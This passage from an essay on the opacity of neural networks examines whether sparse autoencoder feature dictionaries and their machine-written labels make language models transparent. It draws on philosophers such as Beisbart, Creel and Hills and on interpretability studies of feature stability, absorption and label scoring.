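For our email, r and a are both 1, so both rules give a score of 5 and the model forwards it. The labels, strengths and output are the same under either rule. But if the customer had made the same request calmly, a would have been 0. Rule A would then give 2, and the email would stay in the queue, while rule B would still give 5. So the company can't tell from this email's log whether its model would leave calm requests like this one in the queue.

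The company could learn more from the logs of many emails. If it found calm refund requests that the model had forwarded, it could rule out rule A. A list of states therefore provides evidence about the rules, but someone still has to work them out. This is hard when features nearly always occur together or when a rule involves hundreds of features. Researchers train transcoders to imitate a layer's computation, which is an attempt to get some of the rules more directly.

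Knowing the rules may still not be enough. Beisbart mentions John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid where each cell is either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. A child can understand the states and the rules, so the game meets both conditions. Yet it is very hard to see why a large starting pattern develops as it does. A language model could be hard to understand in the same way, even with a clear label for every feature and a clear rule for every connection.

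Creel makes similar distinctions for whole programs. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, such as rule A rather than rule B. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. People can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to compute. By calculating the same model with both, they found coding errors that other users had missed. And nobody can discover that cosmic rays have flipped bits in a balloon-borne telescope by studying the algorithm or the code.

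Tracing a neural network's computation is not enough for functional transparency. Creel says that if we had the weights and an image, we could trace the response of every neuron in a small network and predict how it will classify the image. We would still not know why it classifies the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel therefore argues against Humphreys's expectation that a step-by-step account of a process would also provide an understanding of the algorithm.

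The log of active features is mainly a better record of a particular run. That can be enough for some purposes, as an example from Creel suggests. Researchers at Google generated pictures that an image-recognition network would classify as dumbbells, and the pictures included forearms and biceps. They guessed that the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They had found a fault to correct without knowing the network's whole algorithm, or even which neurons were responsible. Similarly, if the company found a feature for anger in a program that sorts emails, it would learn of something it ought to test.

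A short list of reasons can also be accurate without describing the mechanism. Creel discusses LIME, which takes one of a classifier's decisions, fits a simple formula to the classifier's behaviour in similar cases, and reports the factors with the most weight. For a medical diagnosis, it might report that sneezing and headache, without fatigue, pointed to flu. Creel counts this as a partial kind of functional transparency, and it may help a doctor decide whether to trust the diagnosis. But the classifier never uses LIME's formula, so the formula is little help in finding faults in how the classifier works.

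### Susan learns the labels

Beisbart doubts that knowing every step of a computation would remove its opacity. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Suppose a variable rises above 1 because, one step earlier, it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Beisbart argues that Susan can know all these values without knowing that the earlier ones are the *reason* for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a calculation had gone wrong.

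If Susan also knows every label, she sees that "asks for a refund" and "sounds angry" were active in an early layer, and that "needs a human reply" became active in a later one, instead of seeing only variables. The labels suggest that the model refers angry people who want their money back to a human. Susan may well believe this, because a sensible employee would do the same. But under rule B this explanation is false, because the anger made no difference. Labels can therefore make Susan more confident about the reasons for an outcome without giving her any more knowledge of them.

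One could object that anyone who can check every step of a simulation could also repeat the calculation with one number changed. Beisbart would answer that this is a further ability, which Susan's knowledge of the actual steps does not include. This answer is more convincing when applied to ordinary people than to Susan, since an employee who reads the list of active features cannot recalculate anything.

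Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He means difficult for average scientists who have set up the method and just applied it for the first time. He separates knowing why from understanding why because one can be much harder than the other.

To know why an outcome arose, on this account, is to know an explanation of it. We could explain a simulated rise in sea level by describing the computer's circuits, the computations, or the simulated ocean and atmosphere. The circuits and the computations are too complicated for anyone to know in detail. The explanation in terms of the ocean and atmosphere, according to Beisbart, has three premises:

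- the state in which the simulated climate started
- the laws by which it changes
- the claim that the program follows those laws closely enough

Climate scientists themselves wrote down the starting state and the laws, and they have tests to support the claim about the program. So it is not too hard for them to know why the simulated sea level rose.

Nobody wrote down anything for a language model that corresponds to the ocean and atmosphere in a climate simulation, so dictionary methods try to construct it afterwards. A perfect list of active features would correspond to the first premise, the starting state. The company would also need the laws by which features lead to other features, and good reason to believe that the model follows them. In this respect a language model is more opaque than a climate simulation, because even *knowing* why it behaves as it does is difficult.

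Understanding why is harder than knowing why. Beisbart relies on the philosopher Alison Hills, who in 2016 listed six abilities that understanding why requires. The table applies them to our email, assuming the model follows rule A.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the outcome | Follow a colleague who says that the refund request and the anger together took the score past 4 |
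| Explain the outcome in one's own words | Tell the customer why the model passed the email on |
| Infer the outcome from the explanation | Work out from the strengths and the rule that the model forwards the email |
| Infer a similar outcome from a similar explanation | Work out that a calm refund request would stay in the queue |
| Give the explanation when told the outcome | Name the request and the anger on hearing that the model forwarded the email |
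| Give a similar explanation when told a similar outcome | Say that the email would have stayed in the queue if it had been calmer or had not asked for a refund |

The abilities that concern similar cases are the demanding ones. Beisbart illustrates them with HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a sea level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand this result, scientists would have to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, and what change would have produced a rise of 0.32 metres instead. They cannot draw these inferences without a computer, because the model's equations are too hard to solve by hand.

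Scientists can change the program and run it again, and climate scientists often do. Beisbart replies that this doesn't make the simulation less opaque, mainly because it takes so much computing time. He cites a measurement in which one processor took about four hours to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, a 400-year run would take 19,200 hours, or more than two years. Scientists who have seen many runs can get a feel for how the model behaves, but he expects them to predict the direction of a change better than its size.

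His reply doesn't carry over well to language models. The company can rewrite the email in a calmer tone, submit it again and get the answer in seconds, without a feature dictionary. If opacity is a matter of difficulty, quick reruns should count as reducing it, at least if we allow people to use a computer as part of their own reasoning, which Beisbart leaves open.

Rerunning the model on an edited input has limits even when it takes little compute. Each run shows what the model does with one input, but not why. Rewriting an email to sound calm also changes its wording and perhaps its length, so the result may be due to something other than the tone. With a feature that really represents anger, the company could lower the anger and leave the rest of the email unchanged. The value of a dictionary therefore depends on whether it helps people answer questions like whether tone affected the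 result better than reruns do.

### Which opacity could labels remove?

Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers who try to make AI systems explainable. On this view, opacity is an intrinsic property of machine learning systems. It comes from their complexity and from their being *sub-symbolic*, meaning that they compute with numbers that are not symbols for anything. Labels supply the missing symbols, but they don't make the system any smaller. A decision tree, for example, is a set of nested questions in plain words, such as "Does the customer ask for a refund?" People usually count small decision trees as transparent, but a tree with a million such questions would be too large for anyone to follow.

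Some philosophers conclude that the lack of meanings for a network's internal numbers is not a separate cause of opacity. Physicists multiply volume by density to get mass, and combining two quantities doesn't make the result mysterious. A number inside a network is also a combination of other numbers, and if the network had only a few, people could trace each one's effects without naming it. This seems right for very small networks. In a large one, people need names because they can't trace the effects, so a name is useful to the extent that it lets them skip the tracing without making mistakes.

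People may also be ignorant of different things. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, separates opacity about a model's internal workings from opacity about how the model relates to the world. He reports that the philosopher Florian Boge similarly distinguishes *h-opacity*, about how a model operates, from *w-opacity*, about what it represents. Boge considers w-opacity characteristic of machine learning. If he is right, dictionary methods address the kind of opacity that makes neural networks different from ordinary simulations. Philosophers have begun to discuss opacity together with research on features. Raleigh and Knoks (2025), in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, cite Boge and Creel as well as *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*.

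We can label a feature correctly without knowing whether the model is right to use it. The philosopher Sullivan argues that opacity is largely an external problem like this one. She thinks the inner details of a model matter less for understanding the world through it than the high-level features it relies on and the outside evidence connecting those features to the phenomenon. This is encouraging for dictionary methods, since they try to identify high-level features. But the company would have to look outside the model to find out whether angry customers need human help more than calm ones do.

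Labels also don't explain how the model came to have its features. The result of training can depend on the order of the examples. If the developers didn't record that order, nobody can reconstruct the process, however well they understand the finished model. This matters to a developer who wants to know which examples taught the model to respond to anger, but not to an employee who wants to know why the model forwarded one email.

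The lost record fits Alvarado's claim that some opacity does not come from the limitations of the people who face it and would remain if those limitations disappeared. The two codes for one activation in the previous section may be another example, since no reader, however clever, could tell from the activation alone which code was right. Greif, by contrast, treats opacity as a condition of particular people in particular circumstances. The two views can be reconciled, because it is always a person who lacks the knowledge, but that person may need more information rather than better training.

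### When is opacity reduced, and when is it relocated?

To say that a dictionary reduces opacity, we need the degrees of opacity for which San Pedro argues. His example is a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ from the vertical changes according to

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. No formula in elementary functions solves this equation for large swings, and San Pedro treats it as a problem for a computer simulation. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. If we replace one with the other, the equation has an exact solution for a pendulum released from rest at an angle θ₀:

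θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

Anyone who knows some calculus can check this solution. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one.

He then considers the objection that the expert knowledge might be opaque too, in which case the expert has only "redistributed" the opacity from the computer to the expert. San Pedro does not decide the matter. For the pendulum, at least, the objection seems to fail. At an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, θ is larger than sin θ by less than 0.2%. At 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, it is larger by 19%. A student with a calculator can check this and learn when the shortcut is safe, without trusting the expert. Other shortcuts are harder to check. When climate scientists choose a simplified formula for clouds, for example, their choice may rest partly on experience that they cannot fully put into words.

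San Pedro also warns that a simplification may introduce new uncertainty, as the pendulum formula does for large swings. A dictionary with reconstruction error has the same drawback, since it shortens the description but loses some accuracy.

We can build a working definition from this objection and from the abilities that Hills listed. First we have to fix who the people are, what their purpose is, and what they could find out without the dictionary, including by running the model on altered inputs. Then:

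- A method *reduces* opacity if it enables those people to know more of what matters for their purpose, or to answer more questions about similar cases correctly, without having to rely on something else that is as hard to know and matters as much.
- A method *relocates* opacity if they make these gains only by relying on another part of the system that is as hard to know as the part they wanted to understand, and that matters as much for the same purpose.

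The other part might be the sparse autoencoder, the AI model that wrote the labels, or the data used to train either of them. If people make no gains, the method has neither reduced the opacity nor relocated it. By this definition, someone who reads a plausible label and feels better informed has gained something only if they are right more often about what the model does.

Suppose the company still wants to know whether polite customers get worse service, and another AI model wrote the label "sounds angry". The staff read a few hundred emails, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and find that the label fits. They also predict what the sorting model will do when they switch the feature off, and they are right more often than colleagues who could only edit emails. They have then learned something about the sorting model, so it is less opaque to them. The labelling model is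 as opaque as before, but that no longer matters for their purpose, because they have checked the label themselves.

If none of the staff can read the languages the emails are written in, they may have to trust the label. The feature might actually respond to exclamation marks, which angry and delighted customers both use. To find this out, the staff would have to know how the labelling model arrived at its description, which is about as hard as knowing why the sorting model forwarded the email. Their conclusion about polite customers would depend just as much on how that description was produced, so the opacity has moved to the labelling model.

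Real cases can be mixed, since the staff might be able to check only some of the labels. The answer may also depend on what the labels are used for. An engineer who only wants suggestions about which features to test loses little when a label is wrong, because the test will show it. But if the company relies on untested labels when it reports to a regulator that its model treats polite customers fairly, a wrong label could make the report false.

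## Are features parts of the model or products of the dictionary?

The staff who tested the label "sounds angry" learned which emails activate the feature and what happens when they switch it off, but not whether the sorting model itself treats anger as one thing. Another training run of the autoencoder might have divided the model's activations differently, with one feature for complaints about late deliveries and another for text in capitals. In that case, any conclusion that needs a single feature for anger would depend on how the dictionary's training went. Nobody can easily say why one run produces a feature and another doesn't, so the opacity would have moved from the model into the training of the dictionary.

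### The case that features are real

Some features have properties that are hard to explain by the dictionary's training. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The dictionary was trained only on text, so the link between the pictures and the text must come from the model. When Anthropic's team raised the feature far above its normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

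Similar features also recur across models and layers. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Lan and colleagues that the features of different language models span similar spaces. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but that result is weaker than it looks because the dictionaries may resemble each other partly due to their shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind told them it had started training all of those dictionaries from the same random numbers.

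Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make a more systematic case in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model builds every activation by adding up at most K items from a fixed list of *atoms*, which occur in every combination and don't overlap too much. They prove that any dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must then sometimes use at least K features, and that one with fewer features than there are atoms must sometimes use at least 2K. By analogy, suppose someone who has only seen trees beside pavements coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree in a field, they would need that word and another meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would serve them better.

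The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, but if they do, dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should share the most common ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They counted two features as matching if their directions overlapped by at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a match is unlikely to arise by chance. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, about 70% had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

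These numbers are hard to explain if features are arbitrary. But many features have no match, and the numbers come from models that summarise texts rather than write them.

### Same activations, different starting weights

A number called the *seed* determines the random weights from which an autoencoder's training starts. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each that differed only in their seeds, using the same activations in the same order from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They then matched the features one-to-one across the two dictionaries, choosing the pairs that maximized the average overlap. A pair counted as one shared feature if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions overlapped by at least 0.7.

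By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unmatched features weren't all noise. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicts where the feature is active. In the other run, it was paired with a feature for characters inside longer words, with an overlap of only 0.10. Someone with only the other run's dictionary might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish such citations.

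How much two runs agree depends on how the dictionaries are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement when the training loss penalised the strengths of features than when the encoder kept only the k largest. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activations. Strict matches to the reference made up 2% of features after training on 5 million activations and 29% after training on 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a second run would find the same features.

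### The same region, divided differently

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on the same activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. About 52% of the features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

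The stable features mattered much more to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their being active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Substrings, or fragments of text, were mentioned in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. More training did not eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

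The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied a similar *subspace*, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole layer. Suppose, for example, that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the tip of the hand on a 24-hour clock. One dictionary might have features for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another might have features for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Both can rebuild every time of day exactly with at most two active features. For 4 a.m., the first dictionary uses its midnight and 8 a.m. features at equal strength, while the second uses a single feature. But the closest features in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, so they overlap by only 0.5, and the usual test would find no matching features. Both dictionaries still describe the same circle in the model, and their training determines which times get their own features.

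Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They made 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. Different runs nearly always recovered the other 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They accept that this shows only how instability can arise, and that unstable features in real models may also have other causes.

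Agreement about a subspace is also much less informative than agreement about a feature. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction. A subspace that large also can't be given a specific label such as "sounds angry". The reply therefore defends the claim that dictionaries find something real in the model, but for these features, what they find is the subspace rather than the individual features that people label.

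### Features at different sizes

Researchers also choose a dictionary's size, and this choice changes the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size yields *canonical* units, which they define as a set of features that is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning its members cannot be broken down further.

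They tested completeness by moving features between dictionaries for GPT-2. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the feature captures something the smaller one missed. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered it. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other features were finer versions of those in the smaller dictionary, an effect called *feature splitting*. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that one feature for text in a code called base64 became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text.

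Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

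This is weaker evidence than the Einstein example suggests. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Being able to write a direction as a sum also doesn't show that the model computes it by adding those parts.

However, there is good reason to expect composite features. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary can describe every coloured shape using six features, with two active at a time, or using nine features, one for each combination, with only one active. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular arrows b and q, each of length 1, so that a blue square produces the activation b + q. With separate features, both strengths are 1 and the penalty in the training loss is 2λ. A "blue square" feature has the direction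 (b + q)/√2 and needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both codes rebuild the activation exactly, so training favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

### A feature that misses "short"

The same arithmetic can make a feature unreliable. Because "short" starts with S, an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by building "starts with S" into its feature for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when the second occurred only together with the first, the autoencoder's version of the first was inactive whenever the second was present.

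Chanin and colleagues then found it in a dictionary that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, and anyone reading examples would label it "starts with S". It is inactive on "short", but the model can still name that word's first letter, so they looked for the feature responsible. Feature 1085, which is active on "short" and "SHORT", has an overlap of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it is about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part of feature 1085, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

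Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. None of the published dictionaries they compared identified first letters as well as a simple classifier trained for that task on the activations.

In the company's case, the "asks for a refund" feature might be inactive on emails that mention a chargeback, because a narrower chargeback feature has absorbed it. Staff who counted refund requests by counting the emails that activate the feature would miss those emails. Reading the emails that do activate it would not reveal the gap, since the label fits all of them. Staff would have to collect refund requests independently and check which ones fail to activate the feature.

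Peng and colleagues are more hopeful that training can fix such problems. As they enlarged their dictionaries, the best feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features causes much of the splitting. Chanin and colleagues compared Gemma dictionaries of two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 features, so their results don't rule out a recovery at larger sizes. But even if broad features return in larger dictionaries, someone using a published dictionary has to check whether they have returned in that one.

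### Features from a network that has learned nothing

A more basic test is to run the procedure on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned no concepts, so a method that measures what networks have learned should find little in it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary, then scored each label by how well the language model could use it to tell whether highlighted words in a passage had activated the feature.

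In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. This suggests that the labels for random networks score well because these networks still turn the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can then find a feature for that word, and the label will be accurate, but the feature reflects a pattern in the text rather than anything the network learned.

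Researchers can tell the features of trained networks from those of random ones, but not by label scores alone. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few words. Gerasimov and colleagues also found a difference in stability, since many features from the trained GPT-2 reappeared with another seed but few from a random GPT-2 did.

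Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They gave every feature a random direction and allowed training to move it only slightly, so that it always overlapped with its starting direction by at least 0.8. These dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests:

| Test | Normal training | Kept near random directions |
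|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test involves edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The result weakens one argument that features are real. If nearly random directions also allow such edits, a successful edit doesn't show that the dictionary has found the model's own units.

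"Nearly random" is a little misleading, though, because a direction that overlaps by 0.8 with its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them, each with exactly the right number of features. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. So even if a model consists of discrete features, a dictionary that explains most of the variance in its activations may miss most of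 those features.

### The remainder

The features a dictionary finds rarely add up to the whole activation. The remainder, called the reconstruction error, isn't divided into features, so it has no labels. Researchers who test individual features often add this error back, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the dictionary doesn't change the model's output. Part of what determines that output then has no description.

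The remainder shrinks more and more slowly as dictionaries get larger. Leask and colleagues measured this for GPT-2. The last two columns of the table give the share of its predictive performance that the model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 0% means the model does no better than when the activation is set to zero, or to its average value.

| Features | Mean squared error | Kept, compared with zero | Kept, compared with average |
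|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

A dictionary 128 times as large still leaves about two fifths of the original error. The high percentages are not very reassuring either, because Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 dictionary scored about as well on the easier comparison and still degraded the model about as much as losing most of its training would.

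Some of the remainder consists of features the dictionary is too small to include, like the one for "make sure". Another part is avoidable. A few tokens produce extremely large activations, mostly along one direction, and an autoencoder can use nearly all its active features on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards. This lowered the error on the rest of the activation by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. Engels and colleagues, whom Chanin and colleagues cite, found that some of the error does not break down into directions in this way. If they are right, no dictionary of this kind, however large, could label everything.

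### Must a network be made of features?

The hope of a complete list depends on what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that everything a network represents is a direction in its activations, and that each such direction has one meaning people can understand. The weak version holds only that networks represent some things this way. Examples like the Golden Gate feature support the weak version well, but no number of such examples shows that networks represent everything this way.

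A network might have directions that are essential to its computation but correspond to nothing in its input, like the counter in a computer program that repeats a step ten times. A labelling model that is given only the passages on which these directions are active would describe them badly or not at all.

Some of what a network knows may also have no direction of its own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can follow a rule without storing it anywhere. A chess program may always move its knights legally because many small routines work together, with no single part that represents how knights move. Someone who searched a dictionary of its activations for a "knight rule" feature would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the program did not know the rule. Even where a feature does exist, it may only postpone the explanation. If we explain a model's ability to recognise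 Arabic by pointing to an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how the model computes that feature.

There is also direct evidence that some quantities are not represented as separate directions. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters already in the line as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. A dictionary covers the curve with features that are each active over a range of counts, which hides the continuous quantity much as separate weekday features hide the cycle of the week. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that concepts with several dimensions allow several equally valid sets of features, as in the clock example.

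Defenders could widen the definition of "feature" to include curves and surfaces. That may well describe these models correctly, but a list of single directions would then no longer be a list of features. Widening the definition also makes it harder to say what finding would count against the hypothesis.

### Several maps of one country

Perhaps none of this matters if a dictionary is useful. A road map and a geological map divide the same country differently, and neither is wrong. Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat a set of features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the list the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further, arguing that because several decompositions fit the same activity, researchers should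 treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against other levels of description, such as single neurons or whole populations.

The comparison works for some uses. Two maps can both be useful because people can check each against the ground and translate between them. The same is true of the two clock dictionaries. Anyone who knows both sets of directions can convert one code into the other, and both dictionaries support the conclusion that the model tracks the time of day. Only the claim that the model has a special unit for noon depends on which dictionary we use.

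The map analogy works less well for absorption. A road map that leaves out a stretch of road because another map shows a bridge there is faulty, and a driver who has only that map will get lost. Readers can also check a map's legend to see what the mapmaker chose to leave out. A feature dictionary has no such legend, because its omissions result from training, not from anyone's choice.

Whether the opacity has moved into the dictionary's training therefore depends on which conclusion people want to draw. The company could train a second dictionary with another seed and ask the same question. This takes little compute for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each dictionary. If both dictionaries lead to the conclusion that anger affects which emails the model forwards, the staff don't need to know why either run produced its features.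 If only one does, their conclusion depends on which seed they used, and they can't explain why.

Training a second dictionary from a different seed helps much less with claims that something is absent. All the runs are trained to produce sparse codes, so they may all absorb the same features. If the company wants to assure a regulator that its model ignores customers' nationality, the lack of a nationality feature in ten dictionaries would be weak evidence. The company would get better evidence by training a simple classifier to detect nationality in the activations, and by running the model on the same emails with the nationality changed.

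## How far can a feature's label be trusted?

Even if every training run found the same feature for anger, the company's staff would still know that feature mainly by its label. OpenAI researchers first had a language model write labels in 2023, using passages that activated single neurons, and others soon applied the method to dictionary features. Researchers can't check a label against a known correct answer, so they judge it by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other passages.

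### Scoring a label

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call the language model that writes a label the *explainer* and the one that tests it the *scorer*. The scorer receives the label and some passages, but not the feature's strengths, and has to work out where the feature is active. Researchers use several versions of this test:

- In *simulation*, the scorer estimates the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true strengths.
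- In *detection*, the scorer decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

A common score for detection and fuzzing averages the share of active examples that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive examples that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1.

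In a typical test, *C²R* (2026) had one language model describe each of 128 features per dictionary from 15 passages, and another predict whether the feature would be active on 15 new ones. The second model's judgments matched human judgments 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between them was only 0.74. The correlation may be the better guide, because two judges can agree very often just because one answer is much more common than the other.

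High scores can also come from the way researchers prepare the passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that lists features and their labels. The scorers averaged 0.838. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979. The rule works because Neuronpedia's program cuts each active passage around the token where the feature is strongest, so that token is nearly always in the middle and marked, while the marks in inactive passages nearly always fall elsewhere. Chen had to reconstruct the positions of those marks from the program's code, but a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969.

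The scorers don't seem to have used the middle-token shortcut, though Chen found only 16 test items per scorer that could have revealed it. Still, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label if a rule can score higher without using the label. Chen also found that another public program, delphi, tested each label on 50 passages, 10 of which it had already shown to the explainer.

As a remedy, Chen cut new passages at random points and gave the scorer either the right label or another feature's label. In simulation, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore carry information about their features, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to predicting only about 11% of the variation in a feature's strength. Some of the shortfall comes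 from the scorers, since Jev's correlation with the right labels was higher than Llama's.

Even a well-designed test of this kind has limits. If the explainer reads only the passages with the strongest activations, the label may not fit the weak ones, as with the Golden Gate feature's weaker response to other bridges. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing equal numbers of passages from four ranges of strength. The passages also come from a particular collection of text, and the feature may behave differently on other inputs. Finally, nobody changes the feature during the test, so the score isn't direct evidence of how the feature affects the model's output.

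*From Input to Output* (2026) tries to fill this last gap. A language model writes one hypothesis from the passages that activate a feature and another from how the output changes when researchers alter the feature. It then combines the two, with an instruction not to add any unobserved intermediate mechanism.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested by hand feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The features came from a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. The researchers wrote short texts to see where a feature was active, then strengthened or suppressed it to see whether the model's output changed as the label would suggest.

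Some labels passed both tests. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. Labels for sadness, for phrases like "would have" and for lists also passed.

Other labels were wrong in ways that the label itself gave no hint of:

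| Label | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | Active on the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | Active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
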